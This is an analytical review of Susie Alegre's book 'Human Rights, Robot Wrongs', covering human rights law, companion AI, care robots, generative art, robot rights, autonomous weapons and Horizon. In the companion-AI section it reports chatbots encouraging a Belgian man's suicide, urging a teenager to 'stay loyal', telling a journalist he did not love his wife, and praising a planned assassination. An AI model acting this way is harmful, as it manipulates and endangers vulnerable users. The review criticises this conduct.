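# Susie Alegre's "Human Rights, Robot Wrongs: Being Human in the Age of AI"

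## The book and the human rights law it starts from

*Human Rights, Robot Wrongs: Being Human in the Age of AI* is a book by Susie Alegre, an international human rights barrister. Alegre argues that societies should judge artificial intelligence by what it does to people's rights, and that existing human rights law supplies much of the standard. Atlantic Books published it in Britain on 2 May 2024 (Garden Court Chambers, *Dr Susie Alegre's new book 'Human Rights, Robot Wrongs'*, 2024), and the US edition followed in October. It is a paperback of about 215 pages for general readers. Advance listings carried the subtitle "A Manifesto for Humanity in the Age of AI". The publisher dropped "manifesto" from the cover but still described the book as an "urgent polemic".

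Alegre comes from the Isle of Man and has worked for Amnesty International and for international organisations including the UN and the Council of Europe. She was the island's Interception of Communications Commissioner from 2014 to 2022 and has a doctorate in international human rights law, according to ODPA's *Data, Democracy and Freedom with Susie Alegre*. In her first book, *Freedom to Think* (2022), she told the history of legal protection for thought and asked what happens to that protection when companies try to infer states of mind from data. The *Financial Times* listed the book among its technology books of the year.

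Two events in early 2023 pushed Alegre from that subject to a wider one. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released a few months before, set off a wave of predictions that the world would soon no longer need novelists or artists. The new book opens with this period, which Alegre calls "a time of existential despair". In *Righting AI with Susie Alegre*, a Pondering AI podcast interview recorded after publication, she said she was troubled by the enthusiasts' apparent failure to understand why people create anything, not by the prospect of being replaced. For a writer, she said, "creativity is the work". The other event was the suicide of a Belgian man after six weeks of intense exchanges with a chatbot. In an interview extract on Practice Source, she says she saw the right to life, family life, freedom of thought and freedom from manipulation at stake in his death.

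### The nine chapters

Alegre's *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024) has an introduction and nine chapters. House of Ethics' review, *"Human Rights, Robot Wrongs" by Susie Alegre. We have Read for You*, covers them in the most detail and often quotes the book.

Chapter 1, "Being Human", introduces the book's human rights framework. According to House of Ethics, the book discusses Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face, near the start. Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship in 2017, and Alegre is interested in how such stunts affect people, especially women. Chapter 2, "Killer Robots", covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. It also seems to cover chatbots that encourage users towards suicide or violence. Although the technologies are very different, both threaten the right to life.

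Chapter 3, "Sex Robots", is less about robots than its title suggests. Alegre told The Evolving Leader's *Being Human in the Age of AI with Susie Alegre* that her research found little market for humanoid machines but a "massive burgeoning industry" in chatbots sold as partners and friends. House of Ethics also reports the cases of Rana Ayyub in India and Noelle Martin in Australia, whose faces other people put into fake pornographic videos. Chapter 4, "Care Bots", covers machines for looking after elderly people, including PARO, a furry robotic seal used in Japanese care homes. Alegre asks whether removing human contact from care dehumanises carers as well as the people they look after.

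Chapter 5, "Robot Justice", covers automated legal advice, AI judges and the use of AI in preventing and prosecuting crime, all of which can affect people's liberty and their right to a fair trial. Chapter 6, "Robot Writers and Robot Art", covers generative AI, which is trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, images or sound. Alegre told Pondering AI that she began this chapter with the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes and was surprised to end up writing about the International Criminal Court, which can try people for destroying cultural heritage.

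Chapter 7 is called "The Gods of AI", but what it argues is uncertain. The House of Ethics review moves from art straight to the environment, and Marina Wheeler's long review in the New Statesman, *In defence of the new Luddism* (2024), does not describe the chapter either. In Humanism Now's *Susie Alegre on the Algorithmic Assault on Human Rights*, interviewer James Hodgson included "theological beliefs" among the areas the book touches, which would suit a chapter on AI and religion. In a passage reproduced on Goodreads' *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs Quotes*, Alegre complains that people treat generative AI as "a hyperintelligent magical being that deserves reverence", which would suit a chapter on awe towards the machines or their makers. Neither source ties its passage to chapter 7, so any account of the chapter's argument is a guess.

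Chapter 8, ironically titled "Magical Pixie Dust", is about the minerals, water, energy and badly paid labour that the AI industry uses. Chapter 9, "Staying Human", draws lessons about hype and resistance from the Dutch tulip mania and the Luddites, and insists that people still have a choice about which technology they accept.

### The law behind the argument

Alegre's point of reference throughout is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, after the Second World War and the Holocaust. Its thirty articles start from human dignity, the equal worth of every person. Its civil and political rights include life, liberty, privacy, a fair trial, and freedom of thought and expression. Its economic, social and cultural rights include work, rest, health, education and a share in scientific progress. Article 27 also protects authors'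 moral and material interests in their work, which is important for a book about generative AI.

The UDHR is a declaration and not a treaty. States that voted for it did not agree to answer to a court for breaking it, and Alegre concedes on Pondering AI that "you might struggle to enforce it directly" in most circumstances. Its legal force comes mostly from the treaties and national laws that followed.

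The most important of those for a British reader are the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) and the Human Rights Act 1998. The ECHR, which dates from 1950, binds the member states of the Council of Europe. People who have exhausted the courts at home can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Human Rights Act lets people rely on most ECHR rights in British courts. It requires public bodies to respect those rights and judges to read other legislation compatibly with them as far as possible. If judges cannot do so, they may declare a statute incompatible, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. So when a school or an immigration department uses AI to make decisions, those decisions must comply with the Act, and a person adversely affected by a decision can ask a court to review it.

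The ECHR omits a large part of the UDHR. It covers mainly civil and political rights, with a few additions such as education and property, and contains no general right to work, to health or to take part in cultural life. A separate UN covenant of 1966 covers those rights. The UK has ratified it but has not made it enforceable in its own courts.

Some enforceable rights are absolute, meaning that no reason can ever justify interfering with them. In *An interview with Susie Alegre* (Walter, 2022), Alegre gives the bans on slavery and on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment as the classic examples, and adds freedom of thought and opinion inside one's own head. The wording of the ECHR supports her on thought, since Article 9 provides for limits only on *manifesting* a religion or belief, not on holding one. Most of the rights in the book are not absolute. A state may restrict privacy or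 free expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as public safety or the rights of others, and is proportionate, which roughly means that it goes no further than the aim requires. Many human rights cases are disputes about proportionality.

All of this binds states, but companies make most of the products Alegre writes about. Human rights law can still affect companies through states' positive obligations, which require states to protect people's rights from others as well as not to violate them. The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in 1985 in *X and Y v. the Netherlands*. A gap in Dutch criminal law meant that a man could not be prosecuted for sexually abusing a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability. Although the abuser was a private person, the court held the Netherlands responsible because its law had failed to protect the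 girl's private life. Alegre applies the same reasoning to technology. She told The Evolving Leader that governments should be thinking about the liability of private companies "in ways that then prevent them from undermining our human rights".

Companies have weaker legal obligations than states. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give states a *duty to protect* people from abuse by business, and give companies a *responsibility to respect* rights. A company should avoid infringing rights, look in advance for harm its products may do, and help put right the harm it causes, whether or not local law requires this. But the Principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company solely for breaching them. Someone harmed by a commercial chatbot will normally have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence, consumer protection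 or data protection, or argue that the state failed to make a law it should have made.

Alegre still prefers human rights law, which she described to Walter as "ethics with teeth", to the voluntary codes of AI ethics that many technology companies publish.

### Starting from the person

Alegre starts with what really matters and what makes us human, Wheeler reports in the New Statesman. Other books about AI and society often begin with how the systems work and then turn to what could go wrong. Alegre described her approach to Pondering AI as turning the lens "away from controlling the AI" and towards what in our humanity needs protecting.

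Because Alegre starts with the person, she can ask whether a product should be sold at all, whereas someone who starts with the product tends to ask how to make it safer. Her approach also lets her avoid the debate over robot rights, the idea that machines could hold rights of their own, since her subject is the rights of people.

Although Alegre starts from human rights law, she soon has to consider the technology. When the state may limit a right, whether a limit is proportionate depends on how much the system intrudes, whether it achieves its purpose, and whether something milder would do. Nobody can judge this without knowing how the system works. These questions don't arise for absolute rights such as freedom of thought, which helps to explain why that freedom has such a large place in Alegre's work.

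Her main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that offered to profile voters' personalities from their online data and target messages to them accordingly. Alegre first read about this technique, behavioural microtargeting, in early 2017, and says in Bristol Ideas' *Susie Alegre large print transcript* (2022) that it "chilled me to the bone". She explains her reasoning in full in the 2022 interview with Walter, two years before the new book. She says it may be enough for such targeting to make a Remain voter a little less likely to vote, without turning them into a Leave voter. She wondered whether her own Facebook feed, full of people who agreed with her, had made her complacent before the Brexit vote, and accepts that she will never know.

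Alegre thinks the law should forbid any attempt to read someone's state of mind in order to manipulate it, whatever data the company held and whether or not the person had agreed to its use. In her view, privacy law misses the point because it would focus on the data and the consent. She accepts some targeting, such as showing an advertisement for a tent to someone browsing a camping website, but she objects to working out that someone is miserable at three in the morning and choosing that moment to offer them online gambling.

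Alegre also thinks it matters little whether the profiling works. A witchfinder who inferred a woman's beliefs from a black cat and a wart was wrong, but the woman was still burned. This is a good reply to the objection that Cambridge Analytica oversold its powers, at least where somebody acts on the inference, because a person can still be refused a job or a loan over a false profile. It is a weaker reply on manipulation, because an advertisement that influences nobody has not obviously interfered with anyone's thinking. If the attempt alone counts as interference, the law needs a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary election campaigning. That distinction is more important when the right is absolute, because no interference with it can be justified. Alegre grants that many of the practices in *Freedom to Think* would not violate the right in the strict legal sense. She could name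 one case in which a court had used an equivalent right against microtargeting. In Spain, the constitutional right to ideological freedom figured, along with privacy, in a ruling that struck down a law allowing political profiling of voters.

Freedom of thought is one of the UDHR's thirty articles, and the 2024 book applies the same approach to the rest. Alegre wants to use the whole UDHR, not only its ban on discrimination, because bias is only part of what can go wrong. She does take bias seriously, and told Humanism Now that when she asked ChatGPT in 2023 who had written *Freedom to Think*, only one of the more than twenty names it offered belonged to a woman. But if engineers had corrected the imbalance so that the chatbot offered ten men and ten women, it would still have credited her book to twenty people who did not write it. In the same interview, she says that "de-biasing" the data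 does not address privacy, moral rights or dignity, or the question of whether some jobs are unsuitable for AI however fair the system is.

Alegre makes a similar point about consent. A group of European professional men once assured her that digital identity systems were safe because nobody could access the data without the holder's consent. She asked them what consent would mean to a thirteen-year-old girl in a refugee camp in East Africa whose dinner depended on saying yes. This problem would remain even if the system treated every girl in the camp identically.

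This seems right, and it is the best argument for the book's broad approach. But the law is weakest on some of the subjects that this breadth brings in. Alegre's chapters on killing, justice and intimate life have ECHR rights behind them that British judges can already apply. Her chapters on art and on the industry's hidden harms depend much more on promises that no British court enforces directly. The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment comes from a 2022 General Assembly resolution, not the UDHR, and House of Ethics reports that Alegre herself regrets how "toothless" it is.

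## Human dignity and the replacement of people by machines

Alegre objects to chatbot girlfriends, robot carers and machine-written novels for much the same reason. Her reviewers and interviewers report parts of this reason, which together form an argument with three steps.

The argument begins with the claim that some activities matter because people do them with and for each other. Washing an old man gets him clean, but it also gives him half an hour with somebody who talks to him. Alegre told Humanism Now that when AI is supposed to take over a task, she always asks what the point of the task was. Tedious office emails may have had no point, in which case people could stop sending them. Most of the point of friendship or care is the other person.

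Alegre also holds that a machine can imitate the result of such an activity but not the relationship. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine does well if people exchanging typed messages with it take it for a human. The test, Alegre writes, is "founded on our perception of a machine as human", so passing it shows only that the machine can mimic a person, not that there is anybody on the other side of the conversation. A friend has troubles of her own, gets bored and sometimes disapproves, and Alegre values the disapproval. She told Pondering AI that judgment is sometimes "exactly what's required", although enthusiasts praise AI therapists for never judging anyone.

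Alegre concludes that companies that sell the imitation as a substitute harm both the people who receive it and the people it displaces. The Freethinker's *The end of the world as we know it* (2024), a mostly critical review, quotes her warning that by looking for humanity in machines "we risk losing sight of our own humanity".

This conclusion does not follow from the first two steps alone. A photograph of a friend also imitates her, and owning one harms nobody. An imitation does harm when it replaces the real thing or when someone passes it off as the real thing, and we need evidence about the particular product to know whether either happens. Alegre could answer that dignity is not the same as satisfaction. A care home that leaves a contented resident alone all day with an electronic pet has treated her as less than a person, however much she likes the pet. That seems right, but even here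 the home wrongs her by replacing human company with the pet.

### Artificial women

The book traces the wish for an artificial woman back to Pygmalion, the king of Greek myth who found real women repulsive and fell in love with a statue. Alegre uses the term "Pygmalion displacement", which means humanising machines while dehumanising people, especially women.

Alegre's most famous example is Sophia, the robot that became a Saudi citizen. According to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), a moderator told the robot about the award on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh. The culture ministry confirmed it but did not answer DW's question about what benefits came with it. At the time, Saudi women needed a male guardian and had to cover their heads in public. Reuters' *Saudi women riled by robot with no hijab* (2017) reported that many women pointed out online that Sophia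 had neither a guardian nor a headscarf. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) then made Sophia its Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific. In Eco-Business' *What does a lipstick-wearing robot mean for the SDGs?*, UNDP's regional director said innovation means "taking risks, and being willing to fail". In May 2025, UNDP also launched "Una", an AI-generated young woman, as its Environment Champion (UNDP, 2025).

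Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia was an insulting stunt, but it is a weak example of people being replaced by machines. It is hard to name anyone Sophia replaced. No Saudi woman lost anything to the robot, and the guardianship laws would have been just as bad without it.

Robot executives fit the argument better. Arabian Business' *$10 billion Chinese gaming giant appoints world's first AI robot CEO* reported that the games company NetDragon had put "Ms. Tang Yu", a virtual robot modelled on a woman, in charge of its main subsidiary. The New Statesman quotes Alegre's observation that a female robot can boost a board's diversity "without the risk of maternity leave, menopausal rage or cellulite". The book also mentions Shudu, a computer-generated black supermodel whose earnings go to her white male creators. The clearest case comes from Policy Prompt's *Siri, Tell Us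 About Human Rights and Robot Wrongs*, a September 2024 podcast interview in which Alegre described a technology conference that included AI-generated women among its advertised speakers. The organisers cancelled the event when this came out. They had passed off an imitation as real and had not invited actual women who might have spoken there.

Sexual deepfakes do a different kind of harm. The people who put the faces of Rana Ayyub and Noelle Martin into pornographic videos used real women as raw material, rather than offering a substitute for a relationship with them. The injury to each woman's private life is the same whether or not viewers believe the video. The older idea that nobody may treat another person as a thing is enough here, so Alegre does not need her argument about imitation. The tools have also become very easy to use. Lowy Institute's *AI's war on consent* describes a woman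 in a position of power who, to raise the alarm, made a nude image of herself on a public AI platform in under five minutes.

Alegre's own experience with ChatGPT is another example of women disappearing behind machines. She first asked it who Susie Alegre was, and it replied that she must be a private individual. She then asked who had written *Freedom to Think*. It named a male Australian biologist, who turned out to have written no such book. When she queried this, the chatbot apologised and offered another name, and then another. Alegre told Humanism Now that the only woman on the list was "a man squared", because her first name and surname could both have been a man's.

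Alegre's story about ChatGPT failing to name her as the author of *Freedom to Think* is a good one, but it makes a poor experiment. The book came out in 2022, and the training data behind ChatGPT at the time mostly ended in 2021, so the system had little chance of answering correctly. That doesn't explain why nearly all its guesses were men. Alegre has a point there, since a system that fills gaps with the likeliest answer will tend to name the kind of people who got the credit before. But one conversation cannot show how strong this tendency was, or whether later models share it.

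### Companion AI

In her interviews, Alegre returns to two deaths involving chatbots, one actual and one planned. The man who died, a Belgian whom the press called Pierre, had a wife and two small children and was severely anxious about climate change. While talking with the chatbot, he became convinced that only AI could save the planet. Alegre told The Evolving Leader that the chatbot sent messages suggesting that he loved it more than his wife and asking whether he had thought of joining it. His widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot.

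The other man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle at Christmas 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. At his sentencing in 2023, the prosecutor read out long exchanges with his AI girlfriend. He told it that he was an assassin, and it replied with admiration. According to a news clip in the Policy Prompt episode, it also called his plan "very wise". Alegre asks what a real girlfriend would have done. She might have talked him out of it or called the police, and if she had encouraged him, she might have faced charges herself. This raises the question of what the chatbot's makers should be held responsible for.

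Alegre concedes in the same interview that the chatbot's contribution is "debatable in both cases". Both men were already in serious trouble. The dignity argument has a further problem, because what went wrong was mainly what the chatbots wrote. A company could respond by training its product to discourage violence and direct suicidal users to help. Alegre (2024), in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection*, rejects that answer because it leaves in place "a society flooded with companion AIs". But then she is objecting to the replacement of people, and her objection would have to apply to a perfectly safe chatbot too. Neither case is much evidence on that question, and Pierre's chatbot, as far as she knows, was not even sold as a companion.

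Alegre's broader objection is to what she calls the "corporate capture of human connection". In the New Statesman's account of the book, the phrase refers to machines that simulate love or care. In her later article and interviews, she applies it mostly to companion AI. Her argument is roughly that a company offers a partner who is always available and interested, and the user comes to depend on it and sees less of other people, who are disappointing by comparison. The company then controls something the user cannot easily replace, and can charge for it. Alegre told The Evolving Leader that a firm might downgrade someone's AI partner and then demand a premium to restore it.

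She compares this with coercive control, the pattern of isolating and dominating a partner that is a crime in England and Wales. She cites messages from two chatbots. One told Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American who later killed himself, to "stay loyal to me" and to ignore other women. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he did not love his wife. The comparison works for the effect on the user but less well for intent, because no one at Microsoft wanted to break up Roose's marriage, and a search engine gains nothing by it. Her commercial argument is stronger. Public Citizen, the American consumer group, puts average daily use at as much as 93 minutes, 18 more than for TikTok, and a firm that earns money from those minutes has a reason not to send its users back to their friends.

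Companion AI has grown a lot since Alegre finished the book. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, says that therapy and companionship became the most common use of generative AI chatbots in 2025, with hundreds of millions of users. All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions* cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

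It is still unclear whether AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it. Browning reports studies in which they may reduce loneliness and anxiety, which counts against Alegre's claim that the industry is "preying on" loneliness and making it worse. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* gives her some support, describing research in which some users came to prefer AI to people, and other work on companions that endorse whatever the user believes, including harmful beliefs. But as All Tech Is Human point out, it is hard to tell whether people turn to a companion for what the technology offers or for something missing from their relationships with other people. Someone who already found company difficult may well prefer the chatbot, and that preference would not show that the chatbot had caused the difficulty.

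The records of these conversations support Alegre more clearly. Reviewing the book for the New Statesman, Wheeler notes that makers have withdrawn some chatbots after darker trends in behaviour, and asks what will happen to the data from such private exchanges. Unlike a human friendship, this data can be sold. The company holds it, and if the company fails or changes hands, the data may pass to an owner the user never chose.

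### Care robots

Alegre distinguishes between care machines that help with physical work and those that provide company, and she supports the first kind. Lifting people who cannot move themselves injures carers, and she suggested to Humanism Now that engineers should build exoskeletons, powered frames that a carer wears, instead of robots "with a smiley bear face".

Her reason for preferring the exoskeleton is sound. As the New Statesman's summary of the book notes, lifting someone into a wheelchair is also an occasion for chat, reassurance and touch. A robot that does the lifting alone takes that occasion away, while an exoskeleton keeps the carer in the room. Whether the machine leaves a person there to do the caring therefore matters more than whether it is built for lifting or for company. Even Robear, the best-known robot with a bear's face, was a Japanese prototype for lifting patients.

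Alegre tells a story about a developer who described an emotional AI tool for elderly people. She said it sounded like a dog, and he agreed but said that dogs poo. According to Pondering AI, she then asked him why he didn't develop AI to pick up dog poo instead of replacing everything joyful about the dog.

Alegre's main evidence comes from Japan, which has invested heavily in care robots because its population is ageing. Researchers there found that many of the robots ended up in cupboards. Staff had to fetch and supervise them, which left less time for residents. If that is typical, care homes gave up the rewarding part of the work without saving any labour. However, Alegre does not say in her interviews which robots the staff put away. Abandoning a cumbersome lifting machine is evidence of bad engineering, but it has no bearing on whether artificial company offends anyone's dignity. PARO,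 the robotic seal, has been popular with staff and residents, according to House of Ethics, which also worries that the robot's sensors and microphones collect data about people in their most private moments.

The best reply to Alegre came from Paul Samson, co-host of Policy Prompt, after she had left the conversation. He said that in Canada and much of Asia "there simply won't be somebody available" to do what people would like done for their relatives. Should families in that position refuse a robot on principle?

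If the choice is between a robot and nobody, the dignity argument loses most of its force, because the robot displaces no one. A widow who has no visitors is not worse off for having a robotic seal. But Samson's reply treats the shortage of care workers as inevitable, when it is partly a result of low pay. Alegre told The Evolving Leader that care homes need the money to pay people properly for skilled and exhausting work. A government that buys robots because it will not raise wages has helped to create the shortage it cites. Still, better pay will not produce enough young people in a country that has too few of them.

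British law could apply here. Alegre thinks depriving a person of human touch may amount to inhuman and degrading treatment, which the ECHR forbids absolutely. A court that agreed could not accept a staff shortage as an excuse. But the treatment must meet a high threshold of severity, and a resident with a robot and some hurried human help would struggle to show that it did. The right to private and family life is a more likely basis for a claim, and a court would then weigh the home's resources against the resident's needs.

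### Creative work

Article 27 of the UDHR protects authors' material and moral interests. Material interests are financial, such as being able to charge for copies. Moral interests concern the bond between a person and her work, and include having her name on it. Alegre thinks generative AI violates both. In a passage the New Statesman quotes, she writes that ChatGPT "sucks up all the ideas it can find" and "regurgitates them without attribution", which she calls "intellectual asset-stripping".

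This goes too far as a description of copyright, which protects the way an author expresses an idea but leaves anyone free to use the idea. The complaint about companies copying whole books to train their models is much stronger, as is her practical point that few writers can afford to sue. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI without each having to sue. Article 27 also gives everyone a right to take part in cultural life and share in scientific progress, and someone who uses AI to make pictures they couldn't draw might reasonably appeal to it.

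Alegre also argues that generative AI can only recycle. She told Pondering AI that relying on it instead of on artists would be "the end of the evolution of human creativity", and House of Ethics quotes the book's description of an "AI sausage machine" that turns culture into something tasteless. She connects this loss to the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor has written that the destruction of cultural heritage can be a warning sign of genocide. The legal comparison is a stretch, because the court convicted Ahmad al-Mahdi in 2016 for directing attacks on shrines in Timbuktu that he meant to destroy, which is very different from selling a product that makes novels less interesting.

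Recent mathematical results also undermine the claim about recycling. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* A month later its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Computers have checked both proofs. Credit for the first is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But the models could not have recycled a proof of local smoothing, because no earlier proof existed.

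Defenders of Alegre could say that mathematics is a special case, since a computer can check whether any three points lie on a line and no comparable check exists for a poem. FunSearch therefore leaves open whether AI can write a great novel. But it undermines her reason for thinking AI can't, which was that systems trained on past work are inherently unable to go beyond it.

Alegre also claims that the value of creative work lies in making it. "The work is the point", she told The Evolving Leader. She has written stories and poems since early childhood without knowing if anyone would publish them, and she finds out what she thinks by writing. Even if an AI wrote better than any human, people would still have this reason to write, just as they still run although cars are faster.

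The mathematician William Thurston made a similar point about his own field in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians want human understanding, not just more proved theorems. He thought this explained the unease over the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. People had little doubt that the theorem was true, but they wanted a proof that a person could understand.

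Alegre's claim has a limit, though. If the act of making is what matters, an AI cannot take it from anyone, and a novelist can go on writing no matter what machines produce. But the novelist can lose the income that pays for the time to write, and to protect it she needs the economic rights in Article 27, or a union.

The Freethinker objects that Alegre neglects artists who use AI for prototypes and then develop the ideas themselves. She does accept some uses of AI, including the recovery of words from a burnt Roman scroll and of missing parts of a Rembrandt. She told Humanism Now that when a frozen shoulder stopped her typing, she found she could not compose by speaking, so she wrote parts of the book by hand and read them into dictation software. The software replaced only the typing, and she still did her thinking as she wrote. A machine that supplies fifty sketches might do the same for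 a painter who thinks by reacting to them, and Alegre's own account of creativity gives her no reason to object.

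## Responsibility for machines that kill, judge or depend on hidden labour

Alegre holds that a person, a company or a state must answer for it when a machine harms somebody. She therefore distrusts any language that makes the machine itself look responsible, including talk of robot rights.

### Robot rights and stray dogs

The case for robot rights usually starts from the possibility that AI systems are conscious or will become so. Alegre doubts this, but she told Policy Prompt that even a sentient AI would not be entitled to human rights. Animals are sentient, and the law protects them from cruelty without giving them human rights or human responsibilities. If her dog injures someone in the park, Alegre, not the dog, will end up in court, because it is her job to control the dog.

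Once people treat a chatbot or a weapon as an independent agent, its maker can blame the machine for any harm. According to The Freethinker, the book argues that people who think machines are infallible and objective will let them make decisions without human accountability, even decisions about killing.

This worry has some basis. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. A robot has only the money it is given, so a manufacturer could have limited its losses by giving its robots very little. The Commission did not take up the idea.

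A defender of robot rights can reply that protection and responsibility are separate. A baby, for example, has human rights but no legal responsibilities. Hungary's animal protection act, according to Lanardne Maletics (2026), aims to protect individual animals and to increase people's sense of responsibility for treating them humanely. A law on sentient AI could likewise forbid owners to make a system suffer and still require them to pay for any damage it causes.

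This reply seems right. The dog example shows that being sentient does not give an animal *human* rights, but Alegre's dog does have some legal protection, and a sentient machine might deserve some too. Her objection to electronic persons still holds, because that proposal would have moved liability to the robot.

Dog owners are responsible for their own dogs, but Alegre also wants to show that a state can be liable for harm it did not cause. She uses the European Court of Human Rights' 2011 decision in *Georgel and Georgeta Stoicescu v. Romania*. In October 2000, about seven stray dogs attacked Georgeta Stoicescu, a 71-year-old pensioner, outside her home in Bucharest. She broke her thigh bone and became afraid to go out, and by 2003 she could not move at all. She and her husband applied to the court in 2001, and he continued the case after she died in 2007.

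The court began with Article 8 of the ECHR, the right to respect for private life, which covers a person's physical and psychological integrity. Article 8 requires a state to take reasonable steps against dangers to that integrity if it knows, or ought to know, about them. Nobody disputed that the Romanian authorities knew about the danger from stray dogs. Bucharest had some 200,000 of them, and about 22,000 people had needed medical care after attacks in 2000. The authorities could also have acted, because rules on controlling strays were already in force. But the government could not name any concrete measures it had taken at the time to apply those rules, and argued that society in general was responsible.

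Romania had also failed to compensate Stoicescu. One court awarded her about €400, but she lost it on appeal because she had sued the mayor's office instead of the municipal council. When she sued the council, another court ruled that the council was the wrong defendant too. The Strasbourg judges found a violation of Article 8 by six votes to one and awarded her €9,000, partly for the way the Romanian courts had treated her.

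Alegre thinks the same reasoning applies to AI, because no government can now say it is unaware of the risks. The one dissenting judge, Luis López Guerra, objected that earlier cases had required a risk to an identified individual, whereas the Romanian authorities knew only that strays endangered people in general. He thought governments, not judges, should decide which general dangers to tackle first. The majority accepted a general risk as enough, which is the part of the ruling that helps Alegre most. By that reasoning, a government would need to know only that chatbots were seriously harming teenagers, not which teenager a chatbot was going to harm.

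The analogy is weaker in other respects. The court described the state's duty as one of means, not of result, so a government that had passed a sensible law and enforced it would probably win even if people still got hurt. A court would also have to weigh the interests of the hundreds of millions of people who choose to use chatbots, whereas hardly anyone benefits from stray dogs. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is also much harder than proving that a dog caused a broken leg. Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge at the court, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) that none of the court's key judgments on digital technology concerns AI as such. He expects the court to proceed case by case, after national authorities have applied their own rules.

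Alegre's example of her own dog has a different problem. The law blames a dog's owner, not its breeder, and the person most like the owner of a chatbot is the customer. Alegre wants to hold the developer responsible, who is more like the breeder. She points out that the company that develops an AI product now often deploys it too. That is true of ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself, but less true of models that anyone can download, which can end up with no clear owner.

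### Autonomous weapons

Human rights law forbids states to take life arbitrarily. In war, whether a killing is arbitrary depends largely on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who finds a munitions lorry parked beside a school has no formula for weighing the lorry's military value against the children's lives. The commander has to judge how much the lorry matters, how many children may be in the school and whether the attack could wait an hour.

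According to the New Statesman, Alegre doubts that AI can reliably work out which attacks are lawful. AI is prone to "inexplicably incorrect outputs", and she writes that in a fully autonomous weapon "this means arbitrary killing".

This argument depends on how well the machines work. Frightened and exhausted soldiers misjudge attacks too, and if a machine made fewer mistakes than they did, the argument would support using the machine. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, therefore separates the question "can they do it?" from the question "should they do it?". He argues that giving robots the power of life and death may violate human dignity as well as the right to life. If the weapons keep improving, Alegre will need an argument like his.

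Autonomous weapons also make it harder to hold individuals accountable. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a bus full of civilians. A soldier who did this deliberately would be guilty of a war crime, but the commander who launched the drone did not choose the bus, and the programmers never meant it to attack buses. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so there may be no guilty person. Nor can an AI be found guilty of mass murder, as House of Ethics reports from the book. The state that used the drone is still responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use.

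Alegre proposes a ban on autonomous weapons. One advantage of a ban is that deploying such a weapon would itself be illegal, so a prosecutor would not have to prove who chose the target.

A ban is still some way off. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. A group of government experts finished three years of work in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. It no longer mentions ethical considerations, explainability or traceability, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of all international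 law.

These cuts remove much of what Alegre cares about. The narrower scope leaves out human rights law, although another Human Rights Watch report lists at least six human rights obligations and principles that autonomous weapons affect. Without traceability, investigators may be unable to work out why a weapon attacked or who was to blame.

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the convention's parties (70). But a single party can block consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the parties agreed at the November review conference only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and activists also blame the United States.

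The states that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one among themselves, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind the countries developing the most advanced weapons. Alegre argues that a country should protect the rights of people within its borders whatever other countries do. Her argument is persuasive for chatbots but less so for weapons, because a country that gives up autonomous drones can still be attacked with its neighbour's.

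### Courts

Alegre's best example of people believing a machine over a person is Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office and that did not use AI. Its errors created shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them of theft, fraud and false accounting. According to the New Statesman, Alegre attributes Post Office managers' refusal to accept that Horizon was faulty to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence.

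English law had a similar bias. In 1999 Parliament repealed a rule that required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Courts then presumed that the computer was working properly, and a sub-postmaster with no access to the software had little chance of proving a fault.

But automation bias is an honest mistake, and some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu acted dishonestly. Wheeler, reviewing the book, also mentions their employees' willingness to tolerate injustice to protect a corporate reputation. Better rules of evidence would help with automation bias, but hiding a known fault should be punished because it doesn't come from trusting the machine too much.

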